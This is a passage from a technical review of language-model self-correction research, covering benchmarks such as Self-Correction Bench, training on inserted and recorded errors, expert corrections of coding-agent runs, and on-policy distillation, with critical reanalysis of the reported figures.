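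The comparison matters more when the model gets several rounds of correction. When *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* allowed up to three rounds instead of one, GPT-3.5's correction rate rose from 26.8% to 67.9% and Claude's from 29.1% to 60.8%. With three independent tries at their one-round rates, GPT-3.5 would succeed at least once in 61% of cases and Claude in 64%. If the score counts a success in any round, reflection might therefore explain little of the rise.

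For a fair test, both methods should also generate about the same amount of text. Kumar and colleagues compared 32 separate answers with 16 answers plus a correction of each, taking the most common final answer in both cases. Accuracy rose by 7.4% with the separate answers and by 10.5% with the corrected ones. Matching the number of answers matters only for measures that improve with more answers. Jeon and colleagues trained a small network to choose where to cut a suspect answer, then had the model continue from there after a new instruction. On a 2024 competition, they compared 16 answers treated this way with 32 fresh ones. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was 50.8% for the treated answers and 32.6% for the fresh ones. Sampling more independent answers doesn't raise their average accuracy, so the larger number gave the baseline no advantage on this measure. It did give the baseline an advantage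 on the share of problems with at least one right answer, which was still 83.3% for the treated answers and 63.3% for the fresh ones.

### Self-Correction Bench

Even a careful cut-and-continue test leaves open whether a model lacked the knowledge to correct a mistake or had it and did not use it. Tsui designed Self-Correction Bench, which he revised in 2026, to separate these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. A second language model then checks whether the final answer is right. Tsui calls the relative difference in accuracy the self-correction blind spot:

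blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy with the same error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means the location of the error makes no difference, and a value of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply, although it can recover from the same error in a user's message. If the model fails every time in both conditions, Tsui sets the value to 0.

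He tested 14 open-weight models without special reasoning training on three datasets. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. For GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 inserted errors into the solutions to 1,313 grade-school word problems. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that a language model really made, although not the model being tested. The average accuracies were:

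| Dataset | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own reply | Own reply, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across models and datasets. Tsui also found an average of 62.8% for four models on logic and object-tracking problems, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the three main datasets.

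The two accuracies are more informative than the blind spot alone, because the blind spot is a ratio and can be large when the drop in accuracy is small. On PRM800K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.1% with the error in the user's message and 2.0% with the error in its own reply, a drop of 16 percentage points and a blind spot of 89%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 87.7% and 57.6%, a larger drop of 30 points but a blind spot of only 34%.

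The design also does not isolate the effect of whose error it is. An error in the user's message comes with a new turn, where the model can solve the problem from the beginning, whereas an error in its own reply leaves it partway through an answer. Tsui notes that he could not vary these factors separately, so he attributes the gap to the text's conversational role rather than its authorship.

### What "Wait" and the new turn do

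"Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" helped less, raising accuracy on GSM8K-SC to about 61% and 60%. "Wait" had a weaker effect on the more realistic errors, closing 72% of the accuracy gap on PRM800K-SC compared with 88% on GSM8K-SC, by the averages in the table. Every item in these datasets contains an error, so the figures do not show how many correct answers a model would change to wrong ones if "Wait" were added after them.

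Reasoning models had a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning they corrected errors in their own replies more often than errors in the user's message. A Llama-70B model trained on R1's reasoning scored 91.6% on GSM8K-SC with the error in its own reply and 88.9% with it in the user's message. Some Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off and behave very differently in the two modes. With errors in its own reply, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% with thinking off, 79.3% with thinking off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with thinking on. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data with almost no corrections in it, and a small fine-tuning experiment supports this explanation.

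He also looked for the cause inside two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He recorded each model's internal activations at the last token of an error, once with the error in its own reply and once with it in the user's message. He calls the average difference between the two the conversational-role direction. He then subtracted a multiple of this direction from one layer's activations while the model processed an error in its own reply. With a multiple of three, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random direction of the same size left it at 1.9%. The direction came from GSM8K-SC but also helped Llama on the other two datasets. Qwen improved less, from 19.0% to 31.4%, and showed no clear effect on the trivial questions.

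Changing the apparent role therefore causes some corrections, although Llama still scored far below the 65.2% it reached when the errors were in the user's message. Adding "Wait" seems to work differently, because it hardly moved the activations along this direction in either model.

Jeon and colleagues' results suggest expecting less from "Wait" when a model is correcting its own errors. Adding "Wait" to a reasoning model's failed answers led it to recover about as often as adding nothing. "Hmm" and even "turtle" had much the same effect. Presenting the same words as a new user message raised the success rate substantially. Reasoning models already write "Wait" often, so one more may have little effect. Part of the benefit of a new turn may come from length, since continuations had to fit within the original token limit and a fresh reply may reach an answer sooner.

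### How often models catch their own errors

Tsui took the models' own uncorrected errors from two existing collections, ProcessBench and RewardBench 2, and also presented them as a user's errors. Two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B caught 6.1% to 9.9% of their errors from ProcessBench, and the two models with errors in RewardBench 2 caught 4.3% to 10.8%. Some of the samples are small. For example, one Qwen model caught 4 of its 76 errors on factual questions (5.3%).

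The blind-spot formula isn't useful here because Tsui selected errors that the models had left uncorrected. Accuracy in the model's own reply is therefore zero by definition, and the formula would give a complete blind spot for any model that caught even one error in a user's message. The useful measure is the share of errors the model catches in the user's message. Tsui treats these as errors the model had the knowledge to catch. He calls the share a lower bound because a model that misses an error may lack that knowledge, or may have it and fail to check.

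The lower bound assumes that a model that reaches the right answer already had the knowledge it needed. Some of the catches may instead be lucky new attempts at the problem. Having the model attempt the problem afresh, without seeing the flawed answer, would show whether this is the case.

The low figures still suggest that missing ability is a large part of the problem. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of the errors inserted into word problems when they appeared in a user's message, but from at most 10.8% of its own errors presented the same way. The problems differ, and some of those in ProcessBench are very hard, but excluding its two competition-level sources only raises the share of errors that the models caught to between 10.5% and 12.5%. Prompting or training a model only to check its work more often would probably leave many of these errors uncorrected.

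## Training on inserted or recorded mistakes

Wu and colleagues took the idea of inserting errors from work on self-driving cars. Goff and colleagues (2025) had trained a driving policy only by imitation, and on a real road the car gradually drifted until it straddled the lane boundary. They reduced this drift by randomly shifting the camera's position in simulated drives and training the policy to steer back. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether inserted errors could do the same for a language model, at a lower cost than reinforcement learning.

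### The training data

In their example for 1234 × 5678, only the wrong line is left out of the loss:

| Line of the solution | Counts toward the loss? |
|---|---|
| Multiply 1234 by 8 to get 9872 | Yes |
| Three more multiplications, by 7, 6 and 5 | Yes |
| Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252 | No |
| Ah! I made a mistake | Yes |
| Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252 | Yes |
| Two more additions, ending in 7006652 | Yes |

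Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained errors at random positions, and more elaborate ways of choosing the positions did not help. For comparison, they also trained a copy of each model on each task using only error-free solutions.

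To make the errors realistic, Wu and colleagues looked through the mistakes that fine-tuned models made in multiplication, then wrote a program that produces six types of error. When the program puts an error in an addition, half the time it adds or drops a carry in a column where the digits sum to 9 or 10. Otherwise it changes one or two digits or shifts the result by a random amount. They tuned the error frequencies on a separate Gemma 2 model, keeping those that gave the best final accuracy.

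The Sudoku solutions use only "naked singles", moves into a cell where just one number is possible. Half of the inserted errors were invalid moves, such as a second 3 in the same row, and half were moves into a cell where more than one number was still possible. When Wu and colleagues inserted only invalid moves, the model did not learn to correct errors.

### Good coverage and poor transfer

Wu and colleagues then checked how well the inserted errors matched real ones in multiplication. They took 100 solutions in which a twin had gone wrong, cut each one just before the first wrong step, and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of that step. The twin's exact mistake appeared at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama.

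That test is lenient, since even a mistake that the program makes only once in 3,300 tries has a 95% chance of turning up. More convincingly, for 70% of Qwen's mistakes, the program had a more than 15% chance of producing the exact wrong line. With the settings that Wu and colleagues list, only a carry error can be that likely. So at least 70% of Qwen's mistakes in this sample were bad carries, which were common in the training data. Error types that were missing from that data, or present in badly wrong proportions, therefore can't explain much of Qwen's trouble with multiplication. The figure for Gemma was 30%, so the program's errors matched Gemma's less closely.

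In the cut-and-continue test, the models still did much worse on their twins' mistakes than on inserted ones. Qwen's correction rate in multiplication fell from 99% to 40%, and its recognition rate fell from 100% to 78%, which was the smallest drop in recognition. Gemma's recognition rate in multiplication fell from 83% to 20%, and Qwen's in Sudoku fell from 94% to 8%. Giving the recognition and correction lines more weight in training made little difference. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the output more varied, left a gap of more than 40 percentage points for Gemma and Llama in multiplication.

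Sudoku accuracy still rose by roughly 10 points for Qwen and Llama, though not for Gemma. Wu and colleagues suggest that error injection helps more when checking a step is easier than finding it. But Qwen flagged only 8% of its twin's Sudoku mistakes. Repairing 8% of first mistakes would add at most 8 points, even if the twin had failed every puzzle and every repair had led to a correct solution. Some of Qwen's gain may have come from making fewer mistakes in the first place, perhaps because it learned more from the inserted errors about which moves are allowed.

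### Whether the mismatch is to blame

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models learned to correct inserted errors but did not generalize to the errors that models make in context. They think supervised training has to either match the model's own mistakes very closely or give the model much richer information about how to try something different, and that this helps explain the success of reinforcement learning. However, they did not train any model on its own mistakes or by reinforcement learning, so they did not observe what happens without the mismatch.

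Using a twin's mistakes probably matters little for Qwen's multiplication. In general, though, the error-trained model may make different mistakes from its twin, and the paper does not report its repair rate on those mistakes alone.

A bigger problem is that natural mistakes fall on steps the model finds hard. Each multiplication takes seven steps, and Qwen's twin solved 92% of the problems, so it got an average step right about 98.8% of the time. The 99% repair rate on inserted errors is therefore about what a model would achieve by noticing every error and redoing a step of average difficulty. Of the twin's own mistakes, the error-trained model flagged 78% and corrected 40%, so it fixed about half of those it noticed. It might do no better on those sums if it started from correct working. Llama is a clearer case, because its twin solved only 2% of the problems. If the twin's mistakes were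 spread evenly, it got each step right only about 57% of the time, and no choice of example errors would make up for that.

Weak arithmetic could also explain the missed mistakes. A model checks a sum largely by redoing it, and if it gets the same wrong number, the check doesn't reveal the mistake. Wu and colleagues recognized this problem and added Sudoku because its moves are supposedly trivial to check. That is true when a move breaks a rule, but if it breaks no rule and the cell had other candidates, the model has to work out what else could go there, which is much of the work of finding a naked single. Such a move may even put the right number in the cell, but the scoring still counts it as an error. The fall from 94% to 8% was also on Sudoku, and Wu and colleagues measured coverage only for multiplication.

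The repeated errors fit either explanation. Wu and colleagues speculate that the model learned separate internal mechanisms for computing a step and for checking it, but did not learn to use the check to change the computation. It is unclear how often the model repeats its error. They report that Qwen repeated the original error in 25% of its failed corrections, but also that a model which flags an error without fixing it "almost always" repeats it. By the rates above, the error was flagged but not fixed in 38 of every 60 failures, which would make the share closer to 63%.

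Two studies of models without correction training give some further evidence. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four open-weight model families and found solve rates below 40% even when the models had the error's location. The paper still identifies failure to notice errors as the main bottleneck, but a model that fails with the location available must also lack something else. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), having models revise only the answers known to be wrong raised accuracy by just 1%. Yet when the models wrote 12 fresh solutions, at least one was right for 88 to 91% of problems. This suggests that the flawed text interferes with revision, although twelve tries are more likely to produce a correct answer than one revision.

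### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive control would be to train copies of one model on the same number of examples, with the same correct steps, and vary only the mistake and its position. The training data for every copy would also include some ordinary inserted errors, so that all learn the correcting phrase.

| Position of the added examples | Mistake shown before the right step |
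|---|---|
| Random steps | An inserted error |
| Steps where the model goes wrong | None |
| Steps where the model goes wrong | An inserted error |
| Steps where the model goes wrong | The model's own error |

If the difficulty of the steps is the only problem, all three sets built on those steps should help about equally, including the one that shows no mistake. If the model needs practice on its own mistakes, the set containing them should help clearly more than the set with errors inserted in the same places. The test would use new mistakes sampled from each trained copy, as well as new attempts at the same steps starting from error-free work.

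Wu and colleagues did not train on the model's own errors because doing so requires an efficient and accurate verifier, and they wanted to avoid reinforcement learning. The need for a verifier is a serious obstacle in many tasks, but in multiplication and Sudoku a program can check every step and supply the right one. Qwen's twin fails about one multiplication in twelve, so collecting 20,000 natural mistakes would take around 250,000 sampled solutions, a modest amount of computation for a model of this size.

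*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) includes a small, similar control. One copy of Qwen3-4B trained on corrections that continue from flawed prefixes, and another trained on correct solutions written from the start. Both used the same questions and number of updates. On held-out prefixes, the first copy reached 87.67% and the second 88.33%. The difference is within the margin of error, so training on corrections had no measurable advantage over training on correct solutions. The test used only 25 questions and did not compare natural mistakes with inserted ones.

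### Inserted errors in other settings

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that training on more correction examples made a model try to correct itself more often, but not more successfully. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote responses that start off-topic, admit the error with words such as "Wait, that's not right", and then address the question properly. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mix of these responses, with the off-topic part masked, and ordinary ones. They then pushed the model off-topic by altering its internal activations as it wrote, and continued to do so during its corrections, which may have limited how good those corrections could be.

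Inserted errors can work better when the model writes its own corrections. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's earlier reply, and then used reinforcement learning to reward right answers. The model generated these new answers itself, so they were on-policy. When the conversation contained a mistake, the trained models did 43 to 60% better than models given ordinary reinforcement learning. Because those mistakes were supplied to the model, the results are weaker evidence about the ones it makes in normal use. The stage of training may matter too, since Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2*, report promising results from putting errors and corrections into pretraining data.

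### Recorded errors: STaR and Pair-SFT

A developer can store real errors instead of inventing them. Kumar and colleagues tried this in 2024, before turning to reinforcement learning. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and then revise its answers. They built two kinds of fine-tuning data from the results.

STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on its own successful outputs. For self-correction, that means keeping only the cases in which a wrong first attempt led to a right second one. Kumar and colleagues ran three rounds of this method. Each example contains a revision the model really made, but successful revisions are rare and come from problems where the model was able to recover.

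Pair-SFT, adapted from work by Welleck and colleagues (2023), places a stored right answer after a stored wrong answer to the same problem. This yields many more examples because the model does not have to revise an answer successfully. However, the right answer may take a completely different approach, so that the example shows how to replace the wrong answer more than how to fix it. Kumar and colleagues ran one round of Pair-SFT.

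Neither dataset contains a right first attempt, so neither teaches a model when to leave an answer alone. Kumar and colleagues therefore also trained versions with added pairs in which both answers are right. On 500 held-out MATH problems, the results were:

| Training | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Net gain | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
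| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Pair-SFT improves on the untrained model, whose second attempts were much worse than its first, almost entirely by leaving right answers alone. Out of 500 problems, it spoiled 18 right answers, down from 79, but fixed only 27 wrong ones, up from 23. Its second attempts scored 1.8 points higher than its first, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the gain may be due to chance. When Kumar and colleagues let the Pair-SFT model keep revising for up to ten attempts, it did not improve past the second.

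The right-to-right pairs stopped the STaR-trained model from changing right answers to wrong ones, but also halved the rate at which it corrected mistakes. With these pairs, the Pair-SFT model never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. This is behavior collapse, in which the trained model gives its best first answer and then hardly changes it.

Kumar and colleagues also counted the edits needed to turn the first attempt into the second and divided by their combined length, so that 0 means an exact copy. The untrained model sometimes rewrote a large part of its answer. The fine-tuned models often changed nothing, and Pair-SFT made only slightly larger changes than STaR. The STaR model here is the one trained with right-to-right pairs. Plain STaR can't have changed so little, because its second attempt changed whether the answer was right in 25% of problems.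 Pair-SFT's edits also differed between training problems and new ones, which Kumar and colleagues take as a sign that it generalized poorly.

### Stored first attempts against new ones

The most direct evidence of distribution shift comes from Kumar and colleagues, who repeatedly measured the Pair-SFT model's fix rate during training. They used two sets of first attempts, one sampled from the original model and one written by the model in training. The fix rate on the original model's attempts rose for training problems and rose slightly for new problems, but the fix rate on the Pair-SFT model's own attempts fell.

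The cause is uncertain, because a fix rate can also fall when a model has fewer or harder mistakes left to fix. The number of mistakes was probably not the main factor, since first-attempt accuracy was 52.6% before training and 52.4% after it, but the kinds of mistakes may have changed. Oddly, the finished Pair-SFT model has a higher fix rate on its own attempts than the untrained model, at 5.4% against 4.6%. The rate may have risen early and then declined, or the two measurements may have used different problems or sampling settings.

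Behavior collapse could produce the same pattern without any change in the model's ability to correct mistakes, whether stored or its own. Suppose a model ignores the first attempt and always writes its best answer. Of 100 stored attempts, 47 are wrong, and the model's best answer is right for 8 of those problems, so its fix rate is 8% of all 100. Its fix rate on its own first attempts is zero, because it writes the same answer twice. Pair-SFT was not that extreme, but the edit distances suggest that it tended toward this behavior.

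The results for code have a similar weakness. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The resulting Pair-SFT model repaired 59.8% of faulty MBPP programs written by PaLM 2, compared with 47.3% for the original model. When it revised its own programs on another benchmark, HumanEval, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points, from 56.1% to 54.3%, whereas the original model gained 3.0 points. However, the two tests differ in their problems as well as in who wrote the mistakes, and a model can also repair another model's program by writing a new one. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the loss comes from 7 programs fixed and 10 broken, which is too few to show that revision did real harm.

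In a stronger comparison from the 2025 version of the paper, Kumar and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning method without newly sampled first attempts, and the net gain on MATH dropped from 4.4 points to 0.2. First-attempt accuracy was almost the same in both runs, at 60.0% and 60.4%, so a difference in the number of first mistakes cannot explain the drop.

### A later test with several rounds

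The closest later replication comes from Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models in three rounds, building new critique data from the model's solutions each time. The model from each round then criticized the solutions from every round. For Qwen2.5-7B, critique accuracy was:

| Model giving the critique | Round 1 solutions | Round 2 solutions | Round 3 solutions |
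|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 25.1% | 24.8% | 19.6% |
| Round 2 | 31.5% | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| Round 3 | 30.6% | 32.5% | 24.8% |

The round 2 and round 3 models each did best on solutions from the round before their own, the source of their training data. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed the same pattern. Bao and colleagues attribute the pattern to distribution shift.

Part of the fall occurred because the round 3 solutions were harder to criticize, since every model did worst on them. The round 3 model scored 7.7 points lower on its own solutions than on the round 2 solutions. The round 1 model, which had written neither set, scored 5.2 points lower. If that 5.2 reflects the difference in difficulty, difficulty accounts for about two thirds of the fall. The same calculation for DeepSeek-Math gives about one third (2.6 of 7.7 points). These are rough estimates from single runs, but they suggest that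 distribution shift could explain some of the fall in both models. Training on older mistakes also helped somewhat with newer ones, since the round 3 Qwen model criticized its own solutions better than either earlier model did.

Bao and colleagues also compared complete training methods on 500 MATH problems. Their version of Pair-SFT, which used corrections from a 72-billion-parameter model, reached 51.2% accuracy with DeepSeek-Math and 72.6% with Qwen. Critic-CoT, a supervised method that refreshes its recorded errors over three rounds, reached 54.8% and 74.6%. These results are close to the 53.6% and 74.8% that Bao and colleagues got with Kumar and colleagues' reinforcement learning method. Refreshing the errors between rounds may therefore recover much of the accuracy lost by training on a fixed dataset. But the comparison gives only accuracy after correction, so the differences could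 also come from better first answers.

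## Letting a stronger model continue from the model's own flawed output

Recorded errors become outdated as the student changes, and a stored right answer may have little to do with the mistake it follows. Developers can avoid both problems by letting the current student make new mistakes and having a stronger model continue from them. The mistakes are then on-policy, and although the corrections are still off-policy, each one responds to a mistake the student made.

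Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, tried this with agents that fix software bugs. In each turn, the agent writes some reasoning and a command, a program runs the command, and the result joins the text that the agent reads next. In one task, yamllint, a tool that checks configuration files, was failing to skip the files on a user's ignore list. The student, a 32-billion-parameter model, spent its first 29 turns searching the code and rereading the same three files, mostly 50 lines at a time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then took over with the student's whole history. It read two more passages, found that the tool accepted the ignore list only as a single string, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, and fixed it. Claude's turns then became training data for the student.

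### The procedure and its choices

1. Run the student on a problem with its normal prompt and settings.
2. Choose a point at which to stop it.
3. Give the expert the problem and the student's history, rewritten in the format the expert normally uses.
4. Let the expert continue, either for one turn or to the end.
5. Discard runs that fail the verifier or contain obvious bad habits.
6. Mask the student's part, so that only the expert's text counts toward the loss.
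7. Train the student on the remaining runs.
8. Repeat with the new student.

The simplest method is to stop the student at a random point. In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer and colleagues drew the turn at which the expert takes over uniformly from 0 to 30. Nobody has to find the mistake, and the expert sees a wide range of the student's situations. But the student may not have made a mistake by then, in which case there is nothing to correct. Stopping just after the first mistake puts a correction in every example, but someone has to locate that mistake, which takes a lot of work outside tasks like arithmetic. Lauffer's summary of the work also mentions switching when the student gets off track, which a program could approximate by watching for repeated commands.

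It is unclear whether students learn more from early or late switches. Lauffer and colleagues grouped their runs by the turn at which the switch happened and, for each group, trained a student on 372 of its runs plus 372 complete expert runs. The students solved 31.0% of the test problems after training on switches at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The researchers conclude that later switches help more, but these differences are well within the margin of error for a test of 500 problems.

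The developer also has to decide whether to tell the expert about the mistake. Lauffer and colleagues did not even tell Claude that another model had written the earlier turns. An expert without a hint has to notice the mistake from the text alone, as the student will in use, and may miss it. An expert given a hint may announce a correction that nothing in the visible text prompts, and a student could learn from this to announce corrections at random. One compromise is to show the expert a hint and remove it from the training text.

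The expert can write a single turn, as in DAgger, or finish the task. A full continuation lets the verifier check whether the correction led to a solution. It also saves computation, because the expert processes the student's history only once, at the switch. With single turns, the student stays in control, so it keeps reaching the states its own decisions lead to.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared the two options using Qwen3 students and a 30-billion-parameter expert. In the single-turn version, which follows DAgger, the expert labels every turn and, early in training, also takes many of the turns itself. In the other version, the student works alone up to a certain turn and the expert finishes. They tested both versions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues where unit tests check each fix. Only 466 of the issues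 ran on their system.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Complete expert runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation (explained below) | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Expert finishes the student's run | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Expert labels every turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Labeling every turn did best with both students, but it beat full continuations by only 2.5 to 2.8 points, or about a dozen tasks. Li and colleagues also describe training on all of the expert's labels, whether or not the run passed the unit tests, so the comparison leaves out the main advantage of a full continuation.

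### On-policy expert corrections

Lauffer and colleagues call their runs on-policy expert corrections. They tested these runs on two Qwen2.5-Coder students that had already been trained on complete runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 7B student had been trained on 5,000 of Claude's runs, and its expert was an open 32B model, which made the experiments cheaper. The 32B student had been trained on 2,000, and its expert was Claude itself.

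With the 32B student, 62.3% of runs succeeded in one pass over 2,308 new problems. Lauffer and colleagues discarded repetitive runs and those the student had finished before the switch to the stronger model. They used 961 corrections in the main comparison, equal to about 42% of the problems attempted. On a further 2,476 much harder problems, only 12% of runs succeeded.

Training on the 961 corrections and 961 complete expert runs raised the student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.2% to 39.0%. Training on 2,000 complete expert runs without corrections gave a score 4.6 points lower, so the corrections brought a relative gain of 13%. Combining the 961 corrections with 2,000 expert runs gave 40.0%, compared with 36.0% for 3,000 expert runs alone. For the 7B student, the relative gain over plain imitation was 14%, and the best model reached 20.8%. If the two scores are treated as independent,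 a difference of 4.6 points on 500 problems has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the consistent gains across comparisons are stronger evidence than any single gain.

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the benchmark's hard tasks have faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and the research institute Epoch AI rated the benchmark flawed that September. Faulty tests should affect students trained on different data in much the same way, so the comparison between kinds of data is more reliable than the scores themselves.

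Lauffer and colleagues also trained students on their own successful runs, without an expert. This barely helped the 7B student and made the 32B student much worse, even though every run had passed its unit tests. Some problems are easy enough that an agent can solve them despite repeating unproductive steps, and training on such runs teaches the repetition too. The team therefore removed any run in which an agent gave an identical command three times in a row or read files 20 or more times in a row. This removed 8.5% of runs in the 7B setting and 3.6% in the 32B setting.

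They then tested what happens without the filter or the loss mask, using the smaller benchmark SWE-bench Lite for the 7B student:

| Training | 7B student (Lite) | 32B student (Verified) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Expert corrections with mask and filter | 17% | 40.0% |
| Without the loss mask | 17% | 31.8% |
| Without the repetition filter | 11% | 36.4% |

Without the mask, the 32B student gained almost nothing from the expert's corrections, because it was also learning to repeat its own flawed turns. The 7B student did equally well with or without it, and the paper doesn't explain why. The filter mattered more for the 7B student, whose expert was a fairly small model and prone to loops. Since the mask already excludes the student's loops from the loss, the filter may have helped mainly by removing the expert's.

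In the yamllint run, the student read files more than 20 times in a row before Claude took over. Under its stated rule, the filter should have removed this run, yet the paper presents it as an example from the training data. Applying the rule to the whole run would discard recoveries from loops, which are some of the most useful corrections, so it makes more sense for anyone copying the method to apply it only to the expert's part.

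### How far student and expert drift apart

To check that imitation leaves a distribution shift, Lauffer and colleagues took Claude and two student models trained on its runs, and ran each model 50 times on 10 problems. They used an embedding model to convert the text up to each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers. They then used the Fréchet distance to compare the average and spread of the students' lists with Claude's.

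The distance between the students' runs and Claude's dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. It was similar for the 7B and 32B students, while the distance between groups of Claude's runs stayed very low. The students therefore ended up in situations unlike Claude's, even after training to copy it. It is less clear how much this hurts them, because the distance also reflects differences in style. Each estimate also used groups of only ten runs, which is too few to measure the spread of 4,096 numbers well.

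Li and colleagues measured drift more directly by comparing the student's and expert's token probabilities on text from the student's runs. When the student trained on complete expert runs, the gap between them fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With either of their mixed methods, it stayed near 0.10.

### Why DAgger's guarantee does not apply

DAgger's guarantee depends on the expert labeling the states that the student reaches on its own. When the expert takes over to correct the student, only the expert's first turn follows a history written entirely by the student. If the expert takes over at turn 10 and continues for 20 turns, the other 19 follow a history that is partly the expert's. Once deployed, the student would have to make the first correction itself and continue from the result, which might be a situation the expert never created.

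The verifier narrows the data further because it removes every state from which the expert failed. The student's part of each run also goes out of date during training, like any recorded error. Lauffer and colleagues suggest generating new corrections between rounds, but they did not test this.

### The flawed prefix trap

A strong expert model may do surprisingly badly when it has to continue a weak student model's work. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this the flawed prefix trap in *SCOPE*. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model write four answers to each of 2,000 mathematics problems and kept the wrong ones. They cut each wrong answer at four different lengths and had a 7-billion-parameter expert complete it four times from each cut.

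They also sorted the wrong answers into four equal groups by their perplexity under the expert, which is the exponential of the expert's average loss per token. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the expert had predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 2 means that it was on average as unsure as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. The expert's rate of correct completions was:

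| Share of the wrong answer kept | Lowest perplexity | Second group | Third group | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64.9% | 59.7% | 54.0% | 45.4% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 53.2% | 50.1% | 40.2% |
| 60% | 44.8% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 34.5% |
| 80% | 35.8% | 35.3% | 32.6% | 28.6% |

Recovery fell as length and perplexity increased. Some high-perplexity answers had broken down completely. One contained thousands of repeated digits, and another repeated a paragraph about the Mandelbrot set four times.

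Zheng and colleagues conclude that high perplexity is a sign of damaged text that confuses the expert. If that were true, the gap between the groups should widen as the expert reads more of that text, but it shrinks from 19.4 points to 7.2. The high-perplexity answers may come from harder problems, on which the expert would do worse even if it started from scratch. The experiment can't check this because it has no condition in which the expert starts from scratch.

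*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 4B expert continued 150 right and 150 wrong answers from a 1.7B student. Each answer was cut at up to seven points. For 85 of the wrong answers, the expert could solve the problem from the start at least half the time. Its average success on those problems fell from 82% with no student text to 29% at the last cut. When it continued right answers, its success never fell below 93%. The decline therefore comes mostly from mistakes in the student text rather than from its length.

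The expert often adopted the student's error, and the share of its continuations that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. Yet when the expert was asked to list the errors in the same text, a second model judged 73 to 81% of the listed errors to be real, regardless of how badly the expert did at continuing the text. The test did not measure how many errors the expert missed. Still, like the multiplication model, the expert recognized many mistakes that it failed to correct.

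A stronger model that continues from flawed output may build on the mistake instead of correcting it. When it writes full continuations and a verifier checks them, this mostly wastes money, because the developer discards the failed runs. Discarding them also tilts the data toward mistakes that are easy to recover from. Without a verifier, failed runs can stay in the data, and the student may learn to build on its own errors more smoothly.

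### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the expert writes nothing. The student writes a whole answer, and the expert then reads it and reports how probable it would have found each token. Agarwal and colleagues proposed the method in 2023, in a paper subtitled *Learning from Self-Generated Mistakes*. In the common form that *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes, each token earns a reward:

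reward = log(expert's probability of the token) − log(student's probability of the token)

The reward is positive if the expert gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if the expert gives it a lower one. Some systems, including *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training system built for production use, reverse the sign and treat the difference as a penalty. The average penalty over the tokens the student might write is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the expert's.

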